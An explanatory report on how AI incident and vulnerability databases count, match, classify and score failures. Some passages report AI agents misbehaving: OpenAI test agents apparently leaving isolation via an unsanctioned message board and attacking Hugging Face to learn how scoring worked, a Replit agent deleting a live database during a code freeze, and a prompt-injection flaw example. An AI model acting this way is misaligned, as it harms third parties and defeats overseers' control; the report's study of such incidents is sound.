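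Suppose database A has 200 incidents from a given year, database B has 150, and 60 appear in both. Of B's incidents, 60 out of 150, or 40%, are also in A. If B is a fair sample of everything that happened, then A holds about 40% of everything, and the total is

200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

The two databases contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents between them, so about 210 are missing from both.

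The calculation requires that being in A makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in B. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers break this condition. Suppose that 500 incidents really happened but only 300 of them reached the press, and that A and B both work entirely from press reports. A finds 200 of the 300 and B finds 150. Since B has half of the published incidents, it should have about half of A's, so the overlap is 100 and the estimate becomes

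200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

This is the number of incidents that reached the press. The other 200 had no chance of entering either database, so the calculation leaves them out. If both databases are also more likely to include the most prominent stories, they overlap more and the estimate is even lower. An overlap of 120 would reduce it to 250.

In the extreme case, B contains only A's 200 incidents with new labels, just as the MIT tracker relabels incidents from AIID. The formula then gives 200 × 200 / 200 = 200, so no incidents appear to be missing.

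Errors can also push the estimate up. If analysts fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the measured overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. The estimate also rises if the databases draw on different sources, such as English-language news for one and Chinese-language news for the other.

Mengesha and colleagues cite the epidemiological method but don't apply it to AIID and AIM, which they think probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An estimate from those two would therefore probably be too low, unless poor matching offset the error. A source that doesn't depend on news coverage would help more than another news database. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions to AIM. If it kept each of these separate, researchers could compare them with news reports.

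### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues instead start from a narrow question and look for any data that could answer it. In their SORT framework, the question has four parts and takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

| Part | Meaning | In their example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
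| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, then calculates harm per exposure for each. The trend is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure grow, "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure grows, and "receding" if both fall. Evidence falls into tiers, starting with direct measurements such as official crash filings, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst should call the question "unclassifiable" rather than answer it.

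This fixes four weaknesses of raw counts. A precise question stops two analysts from using the same name for different things they count. The separate exposure estimate distinguishes a more harmful system from a more widely used one. The tiers and the option to decline keep readers from mistaking missing data for a lack of harm. Comparing two periods cancels out any bias that stays constant. For example, if a database captures 1% of cases in both years, the ratio between the two years' counts is still correct.

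For the self-harm question, the researchers started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They scaled this up using figures on ChatGPT's users, its market share and the proportion of users in the United States, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published rates of undesired answers from successive models in difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that about 2.4 million conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew, but their share fell from roughly 60% to 33%, so the researchers classified the trend as mitigating.

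The fall deserves some caution because the improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models. The harm estimates are the exposure estimates multiplied by OpenAI's percentages. The researchers applied those percentages to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, and acknowledge that this may hide differences. They also ran a simulation with rough margins of error, which gave "mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These probabilities are only a rough guide because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, while an error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out.

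The incident databases contributed little to the estimate. AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. AIM had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. Those cases were suicides, a murder-suicide and self-harm, while the estimate covers every bad answer, so one would expect a large difference. Still, surveys and company data can measure harm in private conversations far better than news reports can.

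SORT works less well for deliberate harm. Attackers don't publish how many people they target, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues labelled both cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable". They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak denominator, the number of people criminals could target rather than the number they did. Scams were the largest group in Atherton's summer batch, with 27 of the 148 incidents, so the framework is least useful for the harm that AIID records most often. The argument about constant bias can also fail, because an editor who spends one spring searching the Kosovan press changes what the database picks up from one period to the next.

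### Editing, funding and the hoped-for federation

AIID's editors have to decide where each incident begins and ends before anyone can count them. *Lessons for Editors* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. The editors could treat the scandal as one incident or each family as a separate one. In the summer 2026 batch, they recorded Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users as one incident, but recorded separate incidents for two delivery robots from different companies that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart.

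Some harms have no identifiable victim, such as the misinformation a recommendation system can spread across a whole society. AIID includes such cases, although its editors say they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

This work needs money every year. McGregor, who founded AIID, reports in *Funding the AIID* (2026) that the database has always had a tight budget and that its hosting costs jumped in December 2025. In November, users and perhaps automated agents had downloaded the equivalent of the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies know what users need, but they have a commercial interest in which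 risks look important. Because so few people find and check the material, a sponsor's preference for one kind of incident could affect the totals even if nobody altered a record.

McGregor intended companies and governments to keep their own collections alongside AIID and share them, but *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) concedes that after eight years this federation hasn't materialised as hoped. Companies have held back mainly for legal reasons. Engineers need a careful account of how a product hurt someone to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to obtain the same account. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits waiting. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

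Governments have shared data on security weaknesses for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Data on harmful products meets more political resistance because it can increase a powerful company's liabilities. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them as such and broaden the scope later. McGregor also thinks companies should have their lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements. In the longer term, McGregor wants a blameless culture like aviation's, where people report mistakes because they trust that the purpose is to prevent others.

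Starting with security is probably the most achievable plan, and it would bring in failures that journalists never hear about. But it would also add more reports of deliberate attacks, which are already the best-covered part of the record, and it would do nothing for the applicant with the biased score. Companies that followed McGregor's advice would make their own products safer, but outsiders might learn no more than they do now.

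Other projects merge existing collections. *Wenn KI versagt*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, describes ai-incidents.eu, a register from a company in Düsseldorf that opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including AIID, AIM and MITRE ATLAS. Heute points out that several records may describe the same event, so there are fewer incidents than records. The register also has a confidential form for new reports, which could bring in failures that never reached the press.

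## Deciding that two reports describe the same failure, or the same kind

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two articles about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline says that 54 workers received treatment, and the other that 24 went to hospital. Both articles concern the same accident, so the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists them as one incident. Two delivery robots hit bus shelters in Chicago in separate accidents, but someone studying robot collisions would want to find them together.

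Matching means deciding whether two reports concern the same event or weakness, and classification means deciding whether two events belong in the same category. A matching mistake changes the number of records, whereas misclassifying an event changes which records a search finds.

### What one record stands for

The CVE Program gives one identifier to each flaw that a developer can fix independently. A flaw that criminals use against a thousand companies therefore has one identifier, while a single break-in that relies on three flaws may involve three. An incomplete fix can also lead to a new identifier, as happened with redis-py, the library whose bug caused the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. The first fix left part of the problem in place, and the remaining flaw became CVE-2023-28859.

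GitHub's advisory database (GHSA) and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) give their own identifiers to many of the same vulnerabilities. OSV's record format has an "aliases" field for other identifiers of the same vulnerability and a "related" field for similar vulnerabilities. A program can use the aliases to combine records, if someone has filled them in.

AVID's vulnerabilities include general failure modes, and its reports are specific examples of them (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). One AVID vulnerability can therefore cover behaviour in several products that the CVE Program would number separately.

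Besides incidents, AIID has a category for *variants*, which are events whose causes, harms and systems resemble those of an incident already in the database. If a navigation app sent a second driver into the same lake, an editor could record a variant instead of opening a new incident.

The OECD's monitor (AIM) counts clusters of news articles, which it groups using a four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years. News of a lawsuit or a long analysis can therefore fall outside the window and create a new entry for an old event.

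*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIR, a newer collection of AI agent failures. The team searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidates. They identified possible duplicates by looking for pairs with the same identifier, a shared source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or a similar title. A curator checked every proposed pair, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. An attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has. A vulnerability and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

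Suppose an attacker uses the same two flaws in an open-source AI product to steal data from ten companies. These rules would produce roughly the following records.

| Collection | Probable records |
|---|---|
| CVE | Two, one for each flaw |
| GHSA and OSV | Two each, with the CVE numbers as aliases |
| AVID | One or two vulnerabilities, with reports as examples |
| AIID | One if the editors treat the thefts as a single campaign, otherwise up to ten |
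| OECD AIM | One for each news cluster, so possibly several for a theft that stays in the news |
| AIR | One for the campaign, and perhaps one for an earlier disclosure of the flaws |

All of these counts could be correct, but adding them together would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### How matching mistakes change the totals

Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year. Newspapers publish one article about each of 90 incidents and ten articles about each of the other ten, which makes 190 articles. An editor who matches every article to the right incident has 100 records.

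If a database covers 100 incidents, ten of them famous, it should have 100 records. If the editor fails to recognise 18 repeat articles about the famous incidents and opens a new record for each, the total rises to 118. If the editor also wrongly merges 18 of the less famous incidents into other records, the total returns to 100, but it is right only by accident. The famous incidents now have 28 records instead of ten, and the others have 72 instead of 90. Anyone who used the database to decide which failures were common would get the wrong answer.

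Wrongly merging two reports is more dangerous for vulnerabilities than for news events, because a company that fixes one of the two flaws may close the record and leave the other unfixed. Wrongly splitting reports of the same flaw is more likely to waste time, as two teams investigate the same bug.

Even when a database matches reports without mistakes, its entries can represent very different numbers of harms. To study chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each relevant AIID entry represented. The estimated total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries that summarised many cases accounted for almost all of the 2025 total. The number of entries grew sixfold and the estimated number of harms grew at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase reliably shows how much the problem grew.

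### Matching reports by their text

AIID's editors match new reports by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software that would give them a short list of likely incidents. It works in four steps:

1. The software joins the title and description of the new report, and does the same for every existing incident. It removes line breaks, emojis and very common words.
2. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should have similar lists, even if they use different words.
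3. The software compares the report's list with each incident's list using *cosine similarity*.
4. It sorts the incidents from most to least similar, so that an editor can check the ones at the top.

For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the formula is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the report is (3, 4) and an incident is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For an incident at (4, −3) it is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the first incident would rank higher.

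The researchers used an October 2024 copy of AIID, which contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained the models on 75% of the data, tuned them on 12.5% and tested them on the remaining 475 reports. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports. BM25, an older method that looks for shared words, did so for 58.4%. The best model's score fell to 77.2% when it had only the titles.

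The correct incident was usually first on the list. The best model had a *mean reciprocal rank* of 0.963. This is the average score across reports, where a report scores 1 if the correct incident comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

These good results come from a test that was easier than an editor's job, because every report in it had a correct incident to find. An editor must first decide whether the event is new, but the software always has a top suggestion, even for an event that nobody has recorded before. It would need a cut-off below which it suggested opening a new record, and the test doesn't show where that cut-off should be. The matching may also have been easier because AIID's editors write incident descriptions from the reports they have, so some descriptions in the test may have drawn on the report that the software had to place.

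The paper doesn't break down the typical errors, but it notes that the software uses only text, not other information such as incident categories and sources. The software probably struggles with separate events that sound alike, such as the two robot collisions or a series of deepfake scams featuring the same celebrity. AIID now has about twice as many incidents, so there are also more to confuse. More training data might help. In a separate experiment, top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 training reports to 95.3% with 2,855, although it fell to 88.3% between those sizes.

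Social media makes the problem harder because people describe similar experiences in very few words. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for posts about AI systems that seem to work secretly against their users' wishes. The researchers removed duplicates from 895 reports in three stages. They grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days if the texts were similar enough. Finally, they checked 14 viral incidents by hand.

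A 60-day window catches late reports that AIM's four-day window would miss, but it also allows more wrong merges. For example, if the same assistant deleted two people's files a month apart, their posts might be nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that their method could both miss matching reports and merge reports of separate incidents.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

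METR's investigation found that the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Software that groups news by date would probably split this story, because nearly six weeks separate Hugging Face's disclosure from the August reports, far longer than AIM's four-day window. The earliest articles also came out before OpenAI made its finding, so a program that looked for the same developer in each article might not connect them to the later ones.

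Most human editors would probably count one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) treats an event or continuing episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. AIR's rule for campaigns would also make this one incident. The 700 agents took part in one attack, and counting each agent as a separate incident would make the total depend on how many copies OpenAI ran.

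An aggregator could reasonably record the agents' use of the message board as a second incident. It was a failure of OpenAI's controls, and would have been one even if the agents had never attacked anybody. It also needs a different fix from any weakness at Hugging Face. But a separate record could lead readers to think the two incidents were unrelated.

One incident record linked to separate vulnerability records would avoid this. The incident record would describe what happened and who was harmed, and each vulnerability record would describe one thing to fix. Some vulnerability records might have to be kept outside the CVE list. A weakness in Hugging Face's public service could qualify for a CVE identifier, but one in OpenAI's private test environment probably couldn't, because the environment was never a public product.

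The merged record also combines information that arrived at different times from organisations with different interests, so it is safest to keep each claim with its source and date.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | 11–13 July 2026 |
| Disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Responsible system | Probably OpenAI's agents (OpenAI's finding of 20 July) |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 of about 1,200 (METR, 26 August) |
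| Apparent purpose | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers (METR's interpretation) |

If another investigator reached a different conclusion about the purpose, an editor should add it next to METR's instead of choosing between them. If two sources gave different numbers of agents, averaging them would also be misleading, because the sources might have defined "taking part" differently. Even if METR and Redwood agree with OpenAI, if they relied on logs that OpenAI supplied, they can check its reading of those logs but can't fully confirm that the logs are complete.

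*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many countries' aviation authorities and keeps every source that contributed to a record. Because it keeps more than one version of an accident, researchers can study where official accounts disagree on the 10,757 events that more than one authority recorded. It also publishes its matching decisions and measures how often the matching went wrong.

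### One incident under five taxonomies

Classification starts once the records are organized. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

Five common taxonomies would describe different parts of this story. The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates actual from potential harm and records how independently the system acted. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) links a system's purpose and technology to known or possible causes of failure. AIID offers both taxonomies as optional labels. MIT's taxonomy classifies the cause and assigns one of 24 types of risk, while AIAAIC's fields cover the sector, system, issues and harms. The security organisation OWASP publishes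 a Top 10 list of risks for applications that use large language models (LLMs).

The following labels are a plausible application of each scheme to the Replit case.

| Taxonomy | Probable label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Actual harm, caused by a system acting with some independence | Why the agent deleted the data |
| GMF | Goal: writing software. Method: a language model. Possible cause: failure to follow instructions | How serious the loss was |
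| MIT | Caused by AI, unintentional, after release; lack of capability or robustness | That the agent was able to delete live data |
| AIAAIC | Technology sector; a coding tool; reliability problem; financial or operational harm | The steps that led to the deletion |
| OWASP | Excessive agency, meaning that an application has more power or independence than it needs | Whether anybody lost anything |

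A table that converts one set of labels into another can't restore details the labels left out, so someone has to go back to the original reports to translate them properly. "Excessive agency" could describe an agent that made its own mistake, like Replit's, or one that an attacker had tricked, and MIT has different categories for those. Conversely, MIT's "lack of capability or robustness" could include a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian, which has no obvious place in a list about language models.

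The width of the categories also affects how many reports match. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved described to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When they sorted both into MIT's 24 types, half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company hadn't disclosed either before the incident or in its next filing. For the same incidents and filings, the share fell to 42% when they used MIT's seven broad domains, and to 26% when they accepted a warning about any AI harm.

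The researchers prefer the 24 types because broader groups combine harms that companies treat differently. Under the broader groups, a warning that a chatbot might give inaccurate answers could count as a warning about damage to the whole information system. Much finer categories would be too specific, because a company warning about a kind of harm can't describe an incident that hasn't happened yet.

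### Checking OWASP's list against incidents

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tried to label incidents on a much larger scale to find out whether the risks that experts ranked highest also appeared most often in incident records. Both work on the OWASP list, but their study isn't an official OWASP publication.

They collected 7,714 records from CVE, GHSA, OSV and AIAAIC, of which 6,639 had usable labels. Of those, 6,297 came from the three security databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the records into 20 categories, including the ten on the 2025 list.

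The accuracy of the labels varied widely by category. When the models labelled a record as prompt injection, they were right about 93% of the time. For weaknesses in the databases of embeddings that some AI applications search, they were right only 13% of the time, and they often confused this category with data poisoning. They also struggled to separate prompt injection from the exposure of hidden instructions, because an attacker may use one to achieve the other.

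Some events fit several categories. A political deepfake, for example, contains misinformation, involves someone using AI as a weapon, and may get past a filter because it is video instead of text. Human reviewers also found these cases difficult, so a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

The researchers also applied the taxonomy to 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced 26% of the label assignments. They describe this as modest corroboration, but such a low rate seems closer to a warning. However, 46 incidents from a different kind of source are too few to be conclusive.

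A statistical model then adjusted the count in each category for labelling errors. The resulting ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking (Cohen's kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), and the agreement may be no better than chance. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the data.

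The experts may still be right despite the disagreement. Companies' defenses against prompt injection may keep successful attacks out of public records, and new threats have had little time to cause incidents. Misinformation ranks high in the data partly because AIAAIC has many deepfake cases, many of which don't involve a vulnerability in a language model.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust", based on a test of how incidents were labelled. They had four language models relabel a set of records that a human reviewer had checked. All but Mistral Large had already helped label the main collection. The original method had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.691 to 0.744 for the four models. Its order of categories was also close to the order from the reviewer's labels (a correlation of 0.918, where 1 means identical). This suggests that switching to one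 of these four models wouldn't change the incident ranking much, but it doesn't show that the experts ranked the risks correctly.

The final ranking was also unlikely to move far from the experts' opinion, because the vote of about 29 practitioners counted for 75% of it and the incidents for 25%. A single reviewer, who was one of the people running the project, produced the answer key of 1,200 records and overruled the models' consensus on 553 records. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that relying on one reviewer is the study's main limitation, and they want an independent second reviewer.

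The study also describes no step for combining CVE, GHSA and OSV entries about the same flaw, so one bug might count three times. This would inflate the counts for categories in which open-source bugs are common. Outsiders can't easily check for duplicates, because the published records have internal numbers instead of their original identifiers.

### Fields for failures of AI agents

Kumar and colleagues address the missing details in cases like Replit's by giving each AIR record a set of separate fields instead of one main category. They record:

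- which part of a system the failure affected, such as a coding agent or a browser agent
- what started it, such as hidden instructions, a malicious component or no attacker at all
- whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave a person output that the person then acted on
- how independently the agent worked in this case, whatever its advertising promised
- which safeguards the source mentions
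- whether anyone suffered actual harm, and how the event became public

If a source doesn't mention something, the curators mark it as unknown. They coded the Replit agent as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several destructive commands without approval, but as part of a task a user had given it. Where OWASP's separate list for AI agents applied, they also assigned codes from that list, and a record could have several. Records about AI agents had 2.14 of these codes on average.

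According to AIR's harm field, about 38% of its records involve actual harm, but this percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and failures without an attacker. The overall percentage would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents caused just as much damage.

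The fields can also reveal gaps in safety tests. AIR has 92 failures that happened without an attacker, like the one at Replit. InjecAgent, a test of AI agents, has 1,054 cases, and all of them involve an attacker. An agent could therefore do well on InjecAgent and still delete a customer's database when no one is attacking it.

A second person reviewed all of AIR's records but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would choose the same ones. The authors' employer also sells security products for agents. Because the sources lacked the information, the curators couldn't establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the 487 records, or whether safeguards worked for 390 of them.

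### Merged datasets and common schemas

Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM for their study of company filings. They first removed AIM reports that didn't involve actual harm from AI, then merged records about the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM.

The new dataset uses a language model's reading of the records and articles instead of the databases' own labels. In one case, AIID listed hackers as "deployers" of a Meta AI system, alongside Meta, because the hackers had exploited it. The new dataset counts only organisations that provided or deployed a system. The date when the harm began was known for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in the main comparison. The other 865 had only the date under which a database listed them, which may be later.

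*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same three collections. Its dataset has slightly more items, 9,705, but they are news articles. The researchers processed each collection separately and describe no step for finding incidents that appear in more than one.

This affects their main result. They looked for the actions that companies and governments took after each incident, such as withdrawing a product or paying a fine, and added new categories to an MIT taxonomy of such measures. They report that this expanded the taxonomy's coverage by 67%, which is the 9,629 labels in the new categories divided by the 14,365 in the old ones. If fifty newspapers reported the same lawsuit, it could add fifty labels, so the 67% partly measures how much journalists wrote about each case. The new categories may still be useful, since companies do deny responsibility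 and courts do intervene.

A shared format would make merging easier. Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields for all AI incident databases, including four for private details about the person who submitted the report. They found that AIID had seven of the 26 public fields and AIAAIC had 18, but only five were in both: the identifier, title, date, developer and deployer. Neither database had fields for the version of the AI application, the severity of the incident or its cause. The comparison slightly understates what AIID records, because it leaves out the optional taxonomies.

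Even if the databases had identical fields, they would still differ in what they include. AIAAIC has a record about smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene argue that this isn't an AI incident, because no AI application caused the pollution. The record fits AIAAIC's scope, which also includes controversies about the AI industry. A merged dataset needs a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule will affect the total number of records.

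FLARE-AI, the reporting form that several recipients could share, would collect comparable details at the start instead of reconstructing them later. For incidents already in the databases, a simple improvement would be to record the numbers other databases use for the same event. OSV already does this for vulnerabilities with its aliases. Agarwal and Nene's 30 fields include one for a link to a news article, but none for an incident's number in another database.

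## Scoring severity, and how far scorers disagree

Two records of the same flaw can give it very different severities. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rated one of its vulnerabilities medium because attackers could exploit it only under very limited conditions. The NVD gave the same vulnerability 9.8 out of 10, according to Fluid Attacks, a security company.

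### How CVSS produces a score

A CVSS base score combines eight judgements, called metrics. For each metric, the scorer picks from a short list of options, and the standard gives each option a weight. These are the weights for seven of the metrics in version 3.1, the version most published comparisons use.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Options and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker can attack from | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
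| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much the attacker can read, alter or block | For each: high 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

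The eighth metric, scope, records whether an attack can affect anything outside the vulnerable component's own security boundary. If it can't, the scope is "unchanged" and the formula is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

If the impact is zero, the score is zero no matter how easy the attack is. Scores up to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

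Suppose two people score a prompt-injection flaw in an email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an incoming message. They agree that an attacker can exploit it over a network, without special conditions or an account.

The first scorer reasons that the assistant reads new mail by itself, so no user has to do anything. The assistant can also read, change and delete messages, so all three kinds of impact are high.

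Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The total is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, or critical.

The second scorer points out that nothing happens until the user asks for a summary of the message. This scorer rates the impact as high for confidentiality and none for integrity or availability, because the person who reported the flaw showed only that it leaks mail.

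Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5, or medium.

Most of the gap comes from the disagreement about impact. If the scorers had disagreed only about user interaction, the scores would have been 9.8 and 8.8. They could settle both disagreements by checking how the assistant is set up and trying to make it delete something. They might also disagree about scope, since the assistant could pass the attacker's instructions on to a calendar or a payment system. If both scored the scope as changed, which uses a slightly different formula, the scores would be 10.0 and 7.4.

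FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in November 2023. The new version splits attack complexity in two, so that scorers record the defences an attacker must get around separately from conditions such as an unusual configuration. User interaction can now be "passive", as when someone opens a message, or "active", as when someone dismisses a warning. Version 4.0 drops scope, and scorers instead rate the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately. It also replaces the scoring formula with a lookup. FIRST had experts compare groups of similar vulnerabilities, and a calculator looks up the score for the vulnerability's group and adjusts it.

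These changes should help with the email assistant, because asking for a summary is a fairly clear case of passive interaction. But scorers now have to make eleven judgements for the base score instead of eight, so they have more chances to disagree.

### Scoring the same flaw twice

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. For a Google Chrome flaw that lets an attacker run code when the victim visits a malicious page, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". For an Adobe Acrobat flaw that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 40% chose "network" and 60% chose "local".

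Both answers are understandable, because a PDF may arrive by email but the faulty code runs on the victim's own computer. The official CVSS examples favour "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat, but 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documents. The researchers found that scorers' mistakes had more to do with unclear metrics than with their experience or knowledge of the documents. Clarifying the metrics might therefore help more than giving scorers more training.

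Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of those 59 people changed their severity ratings. The share of ratings that changed may be much smaller. Each person gave four ratings, so if changing one was enough to be counted, the 68% figure could result from about a quarter of all ratings changing.

The survey probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose metrics that experienced scorers had told them were troublesome, and participants worked alone from short descriptions. Participants said that about ten people usually take part in an evaluation at work. Still, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% found it useful.

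### Comparing CNAs with the NVD

Disagreement is also common in published scores. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared 43,997 CVE entries scored by both a CNA and the NVD. The scores differed for 26,931, or 61%. Baines's earlier analysis, *Who to Trust?*, found conflicts in 56% of nearly 25,000 entries.

Scorers in Zhang and colleagues' data disagreed mostly about attack complexity, user interaction and impact. The researchers asked the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts why. Some blamed typing mistakes or vague descriptions. The NVD's analysts said that when important details are missing, they may have to assume the worst case. CNAs often know more, because they have seen the code or a working attack.

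Two scorers can rate the same flaw differently and both be right. A company that distributes Linux may switch on a protection that the original software leaves off. The flaw is then harder to exploit in the company's version, so a lower score is correct for its customers but not for people who run the original. An aggregator should record each score with the product it applies to instead of merging them into one.

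Vendors have a reason to play down their own flaws, but the evidence that they do so is unclear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD when the two disagree. That conclusion is doubtful because the 1.2 points come from a statistical model that compares vendors with other CNAs. The model's baseline is about 1.5 points below the NVD, which suggests that vendors score slightly lower than the NVD.

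Baines tried to find out who was right by checking entries for cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two kinds of web attack that he says always require user interaction. The primary source, nearly always NIST, scored user interaction wrongly in 1.1% of these entries, and the secondary sources in 15%. This favours NIST, but only on one metric, which is easy to check automatically. A CNA that gets it wrong may still know better than NIST how hard its own product is to attack. Baines's employer, VulnCheck, sells corrected scores.

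Press reports of gaps as large as 6.9 points trace back to a tracker that Gamblin launched in 2026. It compares the NVD with GitHub's advisory database, not with CNAs in general. RogoLabs' *Methodology*, which explains the tracker, warns that only about 4.5% of the tracker's CVEs have scores from both sources, and that GitHub covers mainly software packages. In about 7% of the conflicts, the "NVD score" is the CNA's score, which the NVD has passed on. About 8% of the conflicts are differences of exactly 0.1, which two calculators can produce from the same judgements. The largest gap in a collection is also the most likely to be a mistake, so the 6.9-point gap is a poor guide to the usual difference.

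### The Inspector General's test

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reports in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) that its evaluators' severity scores were consistent only 12% of the time in its own test. The report's appendix shows that the evaluators disagreed with one another, although some press accounts say they disagreed with NIST.

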